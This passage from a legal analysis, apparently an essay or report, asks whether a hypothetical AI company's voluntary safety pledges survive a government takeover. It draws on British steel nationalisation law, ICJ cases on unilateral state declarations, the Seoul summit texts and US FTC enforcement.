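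If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, section 3 allows the minister to do anything with the assets that the company could do. Unless the minister specifies otherwise in writing, the law treats these acts "for all purposes" as the company's own. Under a similar law for AI, if a minister released Larkfield's model, Larkfield would count as having released it and would have broken its promise, even if no one at the company had decided to release it.

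Under section 6, nothing that a person does or fails to do in compliance with a direction gives anyone else a cause of action against them. The minister may pay compensation for the resulting losses but does not have to.

According to the Act's explanatory notes, the exemption also covers the results of steps the minister takes directly, but the definition in section 6 covers only compliance with a direction or with a demand for assistance. Courts treat explanatory notes as a guide to an Act's meaning, but the Act's own words prevail. If the minister broke a contract in the company's name, the other party might therefore still have a claim against the company.

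The United States has a comparable rule in Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which protects a company from liability for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the Act. President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report safety-test results.

When a statute of this kind does not mention voluntary pledges, they formally survive, but the order takes priority. Larkfield's directors could argue that a public safety pledge gave them a reasonable excuse for disobeying the order. A court would probably disagree, since such a law is meant to override the company's own choices.

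They would have a better argument if the law limited the purpose of the orders. Ministers can use the steel Act only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the assets. If an AI statute contained those words, Larkfield could argue that an order to deploy a model above its threshold did not secure safe use and so fell outside the minister's power. Larkfield could then use its test results as evidence on whether the order was lawful, which would help it more than using them to prove a broken promise.

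### From orders to ownership: British Steel in 2026

The emergency arrangement lasted fifteen months. By May 2026 the government had provided £484 million in working capital to a company Jingye still owned, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China* (2026). Talks about a rescue plan had failed, and ministers introduced a nationalisation bill that month.

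The bill became law on 15 July. According to UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* (2026), the government made the transfer regulations the same day, and they came into force on 16 July. In Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), a copy of that day's debate, the minister apologised because the regulations had taken effect before Parliament received them. He cited commercial and diplomatic sensitivities and the need to carry out the acquisition outside working hours. Anyone with a contract at stake had little chance to object in advance to how the regulations treated it.

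The bill let ministers take either a company's shares or its property, and the title of the regulations indicates that they took British Steel's property. Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as the government introduced it. Clause 15 let ministers transfer all or part of a company's property, rights and liabilities to themselves, a nominee or a company they owned. Under clause 16, a transfer took effect even if a contract prohibited it or required someone's consent.

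Other clauses made this form of vesting more flexible than the coal Act. Clause 18 allowed regulations to treat the new owner as the same person as the old company, so that agreements, lawsuits and employment could continue. Clause 22 could prevent the transfer from triggering the other party's contractual right to terminate. But clause 34 also let ministers cancel or modify a contract or arrangement between the steel company and a third party, as long as the regulations provided for reasonable consideration. The coal Act allowed the Board to disclaim terms dating from a limited period, on stated grounds and subject to arbitration. According to Senedd Cymru, clause 34 has no such cut-off date.

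UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) also lists a second set of regulations for British Steel, which modify other legislation for the transfer. With that power, a government taking over an AI company might be able to change both the company's contracts and the statutes that gave its safety framework legal force.

If a continuity clause like clause 18 treats everything the old company did as done by the new one, the old company's public statements would count as the new company's own. The new company could then hardly deny having made a safety pledge, though the pledge would be no more binding than before.

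When Jingye bought British Steel for £70 million in 2020, it promised to invest £1.2 billion over ten years, partly to replace the ageing blast furnaces. Outlook India reports that this transformation never happened. The promise was Jingye's, so the state would not become responsible for it merely by taking British Steel's property. Similarly, Google signed the Seoul commitments, so a government that took over only a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind could say that the signatory was still in private hands.

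Since July, the public argument has been about what the state owes the former owner. The minister told Parliament that an independent valuer, to be appointed in the autumn, would decide the compensation, "and that could be nil". Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty between China and the UK, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). Arnoldi (2026) reported in *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* that the company was still demanding payment on 25 August.

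Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* records that members of the House of Lords secured amendments to ensure the valuation takes account of environmental and health and safety liabilities. These amendments affect how much the former owner receives, but they give local residents and steelworkers no new right to have anyone meet the liabilities. Similarly, a valuer could reduce the price of an AI company because its models were dangerous, and the new owner could still release them.

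The statutes treat the main kinds of obligation as follows. A column for voluntary undertakings would be empty.

| Statute | Property and debts | Contracts | Staff and pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England Act 1946 | Stay with the Bank; only its stock moves | Continue | Employer unchanged |
| Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, as first used for Northern Rock | Stay with the company; only its shares move | Continue | Employer unchanged |
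| Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946 | Listed assets move, free of charges securing debts | Listed kinds move; the Board can disclaim some recent terms | Employment contracts move; regulations deal with pensions |
| Housing and Economic Recovery Act 2008 | Stay with the company, under the conservator's control | Continue unless the conservator repudiates them | Employer unchanged; special rules for service contracts |
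| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Stay with the company; ministers direct how it uses its assets | Continue, but ministers can order changes | Ministers can order hiring, appoint officers and pay staff |
| Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026, property route | Regulations choose what moves | Can continue with the new owner; ministers can cancel or modify them | Employment can continue; ministers can replace directors |

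### Larkfield's promises under each form

What happens to Larkfield's five promises depends on which of these models its home government follows. The table assumes that the agreement with the foreign institute is a legally binding contract that Larkfield has no right to withdraw from and that does not mention a takeover.

| Promise | State buys the shares | Statute vests the assets | Conservator takes charge | Government gives orders |
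|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No model above the threshold | Stays with Larkfield; the new owner can have it changed | Stays with the old company, which has no models | Stays with Larkfield; the conservator can change it | Stays with Larkfield; an order to deploy overrides it |
| 2. Publish the framework and explain changes | California's duty continues | The new body may fall outside California's law | Duty continues, but the conservator may be exempt from fines | Duty continues, but an order may forbid publication |
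| 3. Access for the foreign institute | Contract continues | Passes only if the statute or regulations include it | Continues until the conservator repudiates it | Continues, but the law may bar claims over obeying an order |
| 4. Secure the model weights | Stays with Larkfield | The new body gets the weights without the promise | Stays with Larkfield; the conservator sets the level of security | Stays with Larkfield; an order may require it to share the weights |
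| 5. Testing by outsiders | Testers' contracts continue | Testers' contracts pass only if included | The conservator can repudiate testers' contracts | An order may make Larkfield cancel testers' contracts |

Vesting could weaken the promise to publish, even though California's SB 53 requires it. SB 53's main duties apply to a developer that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A new public body that received finished models from Larkfield might not meet either condition at first. A continuity clause might close this gap by treating the new body as the company that trained the models, but California's courts would have to decide whether to give effect to it.

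The agreement with the foreign institute is harder to assess. If the government buys the shares, the agreement is unaffected on the day of the purchase, and Larkfield still owes the institute access before release. If Larkfield refused, the institute would have trouble proving a financial loss, so damages might be small. But that difficulty would also help the institute argue that damages were inadequate and that a court should order Larkfield to provide access.

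Larkfield might have a defence if a new law or official order prohibited it from giving access. In *Czarnikow v Rolimpex* (1978), a Polish state enterprise had sold sugar to a London trader, but the Polish government banned exports after a poor harvest. The contract excused the seller if government intervention prevented delivery. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the enterprise to rely on that clause because the enterprise was separate from the government and had not conspired with it. A state-owned Larkfield whose agreement contained such a clause could therefore rely on a ban imposed by its owner. Its defence would be weaker if the government had only instructed the board as a shareholder, since that is an ordinary business decision.

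Under vesting, the outcome depends first on whether the statute lists this kind of contract. If it does not, old Larkfield still owes the institute access to models it no longer owns, and the institute can hope for at most a share of the money left in the company.

If the contract does pass, a disclaimer rule like the coal Act's would raise the question of whether the agreement was reasonably necessary for the business. The government would say that a company can train and sell models without giving a foreign government early access. The institute could reply that testing helped Larkfield sell its models in the institute's country. An arbitrator could decide either way, but the rule would not cover an agreement that Larkfield signed well before anyone expected a takeover.

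Under powers like those in the steel bill, ministers could transfer the agreement, leave it behind, or cancel it and provide for reasonable consideration. They might have more difficulty if the institute's own law governed the agreement. Clause 23 of the bill covers cases where foreign law might not recognise a compulsory transfer. It requires the old company to help make the transfer effective abroad, but a foreign court could still refuse to recognise it.

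Until a conservator repudiated the agreement, it would have to give the institute access. The conservator could probably call the agreement burdensome if the agreement delayed a release the government wanted. The institute would then receive compensation only for direct losses, perhaps the cost of preparations it had already made. Under a rule like section 4617(f), an American court could not order a conservator acting within its powers to provide access.

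If the government uses orders, the agreement remains in force between the same two parties. Suppose a minister directs Larkfield to withhold the model from the institute, and Larkfield obeys. Under a rule like section 6 of the 2025 steel Act, the institute could not sue Larkfield for this in the home country's courts. A court in the institute's own country might not accept that immunity, but it would also have to decide whether it could hear the case. If the minister instead released the model directly in Larkfield's name, the gap in section 6 could allow the company to be sued for something it had no power to prevent.

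The rules above assume a binding contract. A share purchase leaves a non-binding memorandum of understanding unchanged. A vesting statute that transfers "rights and liabilities" does not transfer the memorandum, because it creates neither, and a conservator does not need to repudiate it. Larkfield's new management could end the arrangement by writing to the institute or by ignoring its next request for a model.

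## When a state is bound in international law by a pledge it did not make

A statute that cancels Larkfield's agreement with the foreign institute might settle the matter in the home country's courts, but it would not release the home government from any duty it owes to the institute's government. Under Article 3 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), whether a state has acted wrongfully depends on international law, even if the state's own law permits the act. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, drafted the articles. Courts and governments treat most of them as existing international law, although they are not a treaty.

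The institute's government would therefore have to show that Larkfield's promise had become an obligation of the state. It could point to a public declaration by the state, or argue that Larkfield's acts now count as the state's own. It could also claim that the promise passed to the state by treaty, or in the way debts sometimes pass from one state to another. A declaration offers the best chance, because a state can bind itself that way without anyone else's agreement.

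### How France bound itself in 1974

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in 1966. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France over radioactive fallout on their territory at the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. It kept testing despite the Court's interim order to avoid tests that caused such fallout.

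In its judgment on New Zealand's claim, the International Court of Justice (1974) reviewed French officials' statements about their nuclear testing plans. On 8 June 1974, the French president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions once that summer's atmospheric tests were over. Two days later, the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that these atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". New Zealand's prime minister replied that this was not an unqualified renunciation, and his government's lawyers treated the phrase as an escape clause.

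At a press conference on 25 July, the French president said he had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last". In August the defence minister said on television only that the government had done its best to ensure this. The foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. He agreed when someone remarked that he had left out the words "in the normal course of events".

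None of this satisfied Australia or New Zealand. Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that the French foreign minister's words fell "far short of a commitment" (quoted in the International Court of Justice's parallel 1974 judgment on Australia's claim). New Zealand's prime minister said in November that France had left open the option of further atmospheric tests.

On 20 December 1974 the Court held that France had bound itself, although both states that stood to benefit had said it had not. It reasoned that a state is legally bound if it publicly declares, in speech or in writing, that it will follow a course of conduct and intends the declaration to bind it. Other states do not have to accept the declaration or give anything in return. The lack of consideration, which would defeat most contract claims based on the Seoul commitments, therefore does not matter here. Because such a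 declaration limits the state's freedom, a court should read it narrowly. The court must also work out for itself, from the words and circumstances, what the state intended.

The Court treated the statements of the president, and of ministers acting under his authority, as a whole, which let it use the plainer statements of July and October to remove any reservation the embassy had implied in June. France had addressed the whole world and had to assume that other states might rely on its words. The Court also refused to read into those words an unstated right to reconsider arbitrarily. It concluded, by nine votes to six, that the claims of Australia and New Zealand no longer had any object, because France had now promised what the two states wanted.

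In a joint opinion published with the judgment of the International Court of Justice (1974), four of the dissenting judges argued that Australia's basic claim was for a declaration that atmospheric tests were illegal, which a French promise to stop could not satisfy. By finding a binding promise, the majority avoided ruling on whether a nuclear power could lawfully test in the atmosphere. That is a reason for caution about the case as a precedent, because a court without such an awkward question to avoid might view similar statements more sceptically, as later courts did.

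France stopped its atmospheric tests as promised. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, which the 1974 judgment allowed if its basis "were to be affected". The Court refused because it read France's promise narrowly, as covering only atmospheric tests.

A promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests is also easy to check because other countries can detect the fallout, but a promise to respect Larkfield's threshold depends on tests that Larkfield designs and on its managers' opinion of the safeguards. Even if a state repeated that promise sincerely, a court could still be unsure what the state had promised.

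### Who can speak for a state, and how clearly

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) draw on the French case and others to set out ten rules. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2006 and commended their dissemination, according to the Commission's record. The principles are not binding, but a lawyer arguing about a declaration would start with them.

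Under Principle 4, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their state because of the office they hold. Other representatives can do so only within their area of competence and with the state's authorisation. The International Law Commission's commentary (2006) discusses a 1952 note in which Colombia's foreign minister recognised Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was void in Colombian law because he had no authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally. A president who needed the legislature's approval to make a promise about Larkfield might therefore bind the state without it, though one government's choice not to object is weak evidence for this.

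Principle 7 requires the declaration to be in clear and specific terms. Any doubt about its scope is resolved in the state's favor. Under Principle 3, a court also considers the circumstances and how other states reacted. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements about not using nuclear weapons against states that had none. The non-nuclear states doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission remarks that the wording supported their doubts. The speakers included a foreign minister and a secretary of state, and the subject was very serious, so a speaker's rank and the importance of the subject cannot make up for weak wording.

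Once a declaration has created an obligation, Principle 10 forbids the state from revoking it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A government that wanted to release Larkfield's model might argue that a rival country's progress was such a change. But the Commission ties this ground to the strict rule for treaties, which generally requires a change that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms what they still have to do, and everyone involved in AI foresees that rivals will make progress. The government would have a better argument if it had promised to follow Larkfield's framework and the framework contained a clause allowing weaker safeguards when competitors move first, as the frameworks of the three large American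 developers do. The clause would then arguably be one of the declaration's own terms.

A government could also admit the obligation and plead necessity, which Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows in narrow conditions. Breaking the promise must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the state must not have contributed to the situation. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states that hold the promise, or of the international community. That last condition would be hard to meet if the government released a model that had failed its developer's safety tests, because the risk would probably extend to other countries.

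### Mali, Rwanda and Chile

In three later cases, one state argued that another had bound itself by its statements, and lost. Each case shows a different reason why a government's statements about an AI company might not bind the state.

In April 1975 Mali was in a border dispute with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, and a commission of the Organization of African Unity was mediating. Mali's president told the news agency France-Presse that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that the statement had bound Mali to accept the commission's proposals. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

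A chamber of the Court sided with Mali in 1986, in the *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)*. It thought judges should be even more cautious about a declaration that has no particular recipient. It said France's case was different because France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without undermining its claim that its tests were lawful, so a unilateral declaration was the only way it could express an intention to be bound. Mali and Upper Volta could have signed an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's conclusions, but did not.

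That reasoning weakens the case of anyone relying on a speech about AI safety. A government that takes over Larkfield could sign an agreement with the institute's government at any time. If it holds a press conference instead, a court may infer that it did not want to be bound.

A Rwandan minister's statement did not bind Rwanda because it was too vague. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Rwanda in 2002, partly under the Genocide Convention, but Rwanda had a reservation to the article that would have given the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. Congo pointed out that Rwanda's justice minister had told the UN Commission on Human Rights that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". Rwanda replied that a justice minister could not bind the state.

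In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice rejected Rwanda's reply, observing that states increasingly authorise other people to bind them in specific fields, including ministers with technical portfolios and even "certain officials". But the Rwandan minister had not said which reservations she meant or given a date, and she had spoken during a general presentation of human rights policy. The court regarded her words as, at most, a very general declaration of intent. A minister's announcement that the government would "uphold the highest safety standards" at Larkfield would be even less specific.

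Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879. Over the following century, Chilean presidents, ministers and diplomats repeatedly said they were willing to discuss giving Bolivia access to the sea. Bolivia argued that these statements obliged Chile to negotiate. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice disagreed by twelve votes to three, finding that Chile's representatives had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not undertaken a legal obligation to do so. Bolivia also argued that its legal grounds, including agreements, declarations and Chile's silence, created an obligation when taken together. The Court replied that since none of them had created an obligation alone, combining them made no difference.

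This does not contradict the French case, in which the Court combined several statements. Those statements were all about ending atmospheric tests, and the later ones were firm. Chile made many statements, but they were no firmer at the end than at the start. If a government repeats every year that it supports Larkfield's safety work, a foreign government gains little by citing those statements together.

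### Attribution covers conduct

A claimant might try to avoid the problem of declarations by arguing that Larkfield is now the state, so the state must keep Larkfield's pledges. The rules on attribution appear to support this argument, because a takeover can make the company's conduct the state's own.

Under Article 4 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the conduct of a state organ is the state's conduct. If the defence ministry absorbs Larkfield's laboratory, everything the laboratory does as part of the ministry is an act of the state, even when its staff disobey instructions. Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If Larkfield remained a company and a statute let it license other developers' models, its licensing decisions would be acts of the state, but its ordinary sales would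 not.

Article 8 applies when a person or company carries out the particular conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a minister orders Larkfield to release the model, the release is an act of the state, whoever owns the shares. This matters most in a gradual takeover, although a secret order would be hard to prove. Article 11 covers conduct that was not the state's at the time but that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. General approval is not normally enough, so a president who congratulated Larkfield on an unauthorised release would probably not have adopted it. A president who declared the release to be government policy and kept the model in service might have.

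All four articles concern who acted. Article 2 also requires the act to breach an international obligation of the state, and under Article 13 that obligation must bind the state at the time of the act. Larkfield made the promise to stay below the threshold, and it owed no state a duty under international law. The ministry acts for the state when it releases the model, but breaking Larkfield's promise does not in itself breach international law. Even a signed contract does not change this by itself, because a state that breaks a contract does not automatically break international law.

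The Tehran hostage crisis shows how the two requirements work together. Militants seized the US embassy in November 1979, and the International Court of Justice held in 1980 that their occupation became an act of Iran once the Iranian authorities endorsed it and decided to continue it. Iran was responsible because it already had treaty obligations to protect embassies and diplomats. If no such treaties or customary rules had existed, attributing the occupation to Iran would not have made it responsible.

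Making a pledge is conduct, but a state that adopts Larkfield's conduct under Article 11 is not thereby bound by the pledge, because a state's responsibility for an act is separate from an official's power to commit the state. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of an organ that exceeds its authority, whereas under the Guiding Principles a declaration by someone without authority does not bind the state. If the president says that the government adopts Larkfield's pledge as its own, any obligation comes from the president's statement, which has to pass the tests for declarations.

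Attribution is still important where the state has obligations that do not depend on the pledge. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention must not develop such weapons or help anyone acquire them. Under customary law, a state must also not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. It is unsettled whether releasing a general-purpose model could breach either duty, and the answer would depend heavily on what the state knew. Larkfield's framework and test results could be evidence that officials had been warned about a specific danger and released the model anyway, much as a family suing for negligence could use them to show that the company foresaw an attack.

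### Why a company's contract is not a treaty

The foreign institute has a signed agreement with the company, and its government might argue that this amounts to a treaty because the parties are a public body and a company that is now state-controlled. Britain made a similar argument in 1951, after Iran nationalised its oil industry and took over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's operations.

The company had held a concession from the Iranian government since 1933. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties and conventions it had entered into after a certain date in 1932, so Britain needed the concession to count as a treaty or convention. Britain made a reasonable argument that it was both a contract with the company and an agreement between the two governments. Iran had cancelled an earlier concession in 1932, Britain had taken that dispute to the Council of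 the League of Nations, and the Council's rapporteur had helped with the negotiations that led to the new concession.

The Court rejected this in July 1952 and held by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. Britain was not a party to the concession, which regulated only the relations between Iran and the company, even though both governments had played a part in bringing it about. The Court's British president, Sir Arnold McNair, agreed that it lacked jurisdiction.

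The same reasoning applies to Larkfield's promise to a foreign public body, even though the 1933 promise was made by a government to a foreign company. A treaty needs states, or bodies acting for them, on both sides, and they must intend international law to govern it. Larkfield signed for itself, and its home government may have encouraged the agreement, or even helped draft it, without becoming a party. The same is true of other corporate agreements that governments helped shape, such as the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42.

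The position becomes less clear if a ministry absorbs Larkfield. The agreement would then have a state organ on each side, but a contract governed by English or Californian law does not become a treaty merely because one party's status has changed. If the ministry and the institute later renewed the arrangement, they might create a treaty, whatever they called the document. In 1994 the International Court of Justice found that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding international agreement. Officials who want to avoid creating a treaty usually state in the text that it creates no legal obligations.

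### Why the law of state succession does not apply

The 1978 Vienna Convention on succession to treaties defines succession as one state replacing another in responsibility for the international relations of a territory. For example, after Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the International Court of Justice later held that Czechoslovakia's treaty with Hungary about dams on the Danube had passed to Slovakia. Although people also speak of successor companies, the convention's definition does not cover a government that takes over a company.

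When a government takes over Larkfield, no state disappears or gives up territory, and the home government remains responsible for the country's international relations. The rules on state succession also concern obligations that the earlier state owed under international law, and Larkfield, as a private company, had none to pass on.

No general rule of international law requires a state that takes over a company to honor the company's safety pledges. The idea that it should has some moral appeal, since a government that takes the benefits of a business should arguably take its burdens too. Domestic takeover laws often follow that idea for listed contracts and debts, but they do so because a legislature wrote it into the statute.

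A new government does, however, remain bound by what its predecessors agreed on the state's behalf. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, held as arbitrator that Costa Rica could be answerable for the acts of the Tinoco regime, which had seized power in 1917, even though Britain had never recognised that regime. If a president makes a binding declaration about Larkfield, the election of a new president will not end it.

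### What states agreed to at Seoul

The natural place to look for a state's consent to the companies' pledges is the documents that governments issued at the Seoul summit, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. In the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI and, in that connection, "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Diplomats choose such verbs carefully. To note a document is to acknowledge that it exists, whereas in the next paragraph the same leaders "welcome" a statement on scientific cooperation.

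The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. In it, they "recognize our role" in establishing frameworks for managing risk and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models from their own countries. They also "plan to collaborate" with companies and others to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe, and aim to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They write "we are committed" four times, about supporting innovation, widening access to AI resources, promoting education and advancing the technology, but never in the part on safety.

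The UK Government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, makes the statement sound firmer. It says the countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and had "committed to" working with companies on safeguards. A lawyer would go by the statement itself, which all the ministers approved. The press release also quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would collaborate on deciding where risks become severe. She did not suggest that any country had promised not to release a model. The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without agreed thresholds, and neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed its main declaration.

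Ministers referred to frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, wording that also leaves out some of the models that would be most worrying after a takeover. If a defence ministry took Larkfield's model for its own use and never sold or published it, even this modest statement would arguably not cover it.

Among the signatory companies' home governments, the United States, South Korea, Canada and France joined both the Declaration and the Ministerial Statement. The United Arab Emirates joined only the Statement, in which ministers did not mention the companies' commitments by name. China sent representatives to the summit, but it did not join the Declaration, and the UK Government does not list it among the Statement's signatories. The Chinese government has therefore not even noted in these texts the pledges of the three Chinese companies.

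South Korea is the most exposed, because it announced the pledges jointly with Britain and is home to two of the companies that made them. If it took over Naver and dropped the company's pledge, other governments could fairly say that South Korea had presented that pledge to the world. But it presented the pledge as a company's voluntary commitment, and a court reading the announcement narrowly would be unlikely to find a guarantee in it.

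### Three things a government might say about Larkfield

A week after the takeover, the president of Larkfield's home country tells a press conference, "We will keep Larkfield's safety framework." The president has the authority to bind the state, and the statement is public. It names a particular document, which makes it more specific than the Rwandan minister's words.

A claim that the president's statement about keeping the framework binds the state would probably still fail. The president addressed nobody in particular, on an occasion where politicians often speak loosely, and could have offered other governments an agreement. The president may also have been speaking as the company's new owner about how it will be run, without meaning to promise other states anything. Even if a court found an obligation, it would have to decide what "keep" means. On a narrow reading, the state has promised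 to follow whatever version of the framework is in force, which leaves it as free to raise the threshold as the company was.

The result could be different if the institute's government had asked the president in writing whether the state would release any model above the threshold published on a given date, and the president had answered that it would not. In 1919, when a Danish diplomat raised Denmark's claim to Greenland, Norway's foreign minister replied that Norway would make no difficulties over it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor, held in 1933 that this reply bound Norway. Lawyers still argue about whether it was a unilateral declaration, because Denmark had offered something in the same talks. But a direct answer to a government with a clear interest in the matter is much harder to dismiss than a remark to the press.

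Suppose that the head of the agency running Larkfield says that the framework "remains valuable guidance for our work". The first problem is that the speaker may lack the authority to bind the state. Under the judgment in the Rwandan case, officials may be able to bind a state in their own field, but only if the state has authorised them, and authority to run a laboratory does not obviously include authority to make commitments to foreign governments. Canada relied on a 1965 letter from an official at the US Bureau of Land Management in a dispute with the United States over their sea boundary. In 1984 a chamber of the Court held that Canada could not treat the letter, which concerned a technical matter, as an official American declaration about the country's boundaries.

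Calling the framework "guidance" is an even bigger problem, because people use that word when they want to remain free to depart from something. The government could also cite the agency head's remark to show that the president's promise, made the same week, was never meant to be binding, since a court reads related statements together. But if the promise had already created an obligation, the agency head could not undo it by later describing the framework differently.

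In the last case, nobody in government says anything, but Larkfield's website still displays the framework and the company keeps publishing reports about its tests. The International Law Commission accepts that silence can sometimes bind a state if other states may reasonably rely on it, but its principles cover only formal declarations.

The leading example is a dispute over the temple of Preah Vihear, on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1908 France, which then ruled Cambodia, sent Siam (now Thailand) maps that put the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam did not object for decades, and the Court held in 1962 that Thailand had accepted the border they showed. Silence counted as acceptance because any government that disagreed about its own frontier would be expected to say so. In the Bolivian case, by contrast, the Court found that Bolivia had not identified any statement to which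 Chile needed to reply.

When a state-owned company leaves an old page online, its government has no claim from another state to answer. Even if the government ordered Larkfield to keep publishing, making the publication an act of the state, the company would still be describing its own policy. Another government could make such a claim by sending a diplomatic note saying that it regards the new owner as bound by the threshold and is acting on that basis. A government that left the note unanswered for years would risk being treated as having consented, though one unanswered note would be weak evidence of consent.

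### Governments that relied on the pledges

Other governments may find this too forgiving. The institute's government, for example, may have decided against a licensing law, or let its hospitals build their systems on Larkfield's models, because companies like Larkfield had promised to be careful. Now the state that owns Larkfield wants to ignore the pledge that influenced those decisions.

International law has a doctrine of estoppel for some cases like this, but it is stricter than the American doctrine of promissory estoppel. The state itself must have made a clear representation to another state, which then relied on it to its own detriment or to the first state's advantage. In the Bolivian case, the Court held that Chile had never represented that it was obliged to negotiate, and that Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position in reliance on what Chile did say. The institute's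 government could perhaps prove that it relied on the pledge, but it would struggle to show that the home state made the representation, because Larkfield made the pledge when the home government did not control the company.

Bolivia also argued that Chile's conduct had given it legitimate expectations. The Court noted that arbitrators use this idea when foreign investors sue under treaties that guarantee fair treatment, but it refused to recognise legitimate expectations as a general source of obligations between states. Under Principle 10, reliance matters only when a court is deciding whether a state may revoke an obligation it already has.

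This outcome is also somewhat fair. The companies called their commitments voluntary and warned that their approaches might change, so a government that agreed not to pass a law in exchange for them took a known risk when it could have passed the law or obtained a treaty.

Reliance after the takeover can support an estoppel argument if the state has made a pledge of its own. Suppose the institute's government threatens to remove Larkfield's models from its hospitals, and the home country's foreign minister writes to say that the state will not release any model above the current threshold. The hospitals keep the models and spend another year building on them. The letter would probably bind the state as a declaration. Estoppel would give the institute's government a second argument, because the state made the representation itself and gained something from it, and the other side would suffer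 if the state went back on its word. A government that depends on Larkfield's pledge therefore has good reason to write to the new owner as soon as it hears of the takeover, and to ask for an answer from someone who can bind the state.

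## Who can enforce a pledge before and after a takeover

A foreign minister's letter might bind Larkfield's home state under international law, but the institute's government could take a breach to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in 1986. People who want an AI company to keep its pledges therefore rely mostly on regulators, ordinary courts, and the investors, customers and staff the company needs. Each of these is an enforcement lever, a means of making a company keep a pledge or penalizing it for breaking one.

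From here on, suppose that Larkfield is a California company with annual sales of $40 billion and that the US federal government takes it over. The government might buy all the shares and keep Larkfield as a separate company, which would make it a state-owned enterprise. Or it might move Larkfield's laboratory into the Defense Department, which is a state organ.

### Deceptive statements about safety

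The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under Section 5 of its founding statute. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that a contract existed or that any particular person relied on the statement, so it can act on voluntary pledges that cannot be enforced under contract law. If Larkfield tells customers that it tests every model against its threshold but doesn't, the FTC has grounds for a case.

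The FTC's case is much weaker if Larkfield openly withdraws the pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. For a first violation, the FTC can generally obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks the order.

In 2026 the FTC opened a broad investigation into the safety of AI systems. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that it was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The day before, technology executives had signed voluntary principles at the White House that President Trump called "morally" binding. In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas asked for documents about security incidents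 and safeguards, and for some marketing materials. Investigators could use this material to check the companies' statements against their conduct.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, seeking penalties and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Most allegations concern harm to individual users, such as dangerous medical advice (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI*, 2026). But if the states win, the same reasoning could apply to a false statement about a risk threshold.

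After a takeover, enforcement depends largely on whom Section 5 covers. It applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the statute defines a corporation as one that does business for its own or its members' profit. A government-owned Larkfield that still sold its models for profit would probably qualify, but the Defense Department almost certainly would not. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the US Postal Service was not a "person" under the antitrust laws because it was part of the federal government, and a court would probably read Section 5 the same way.

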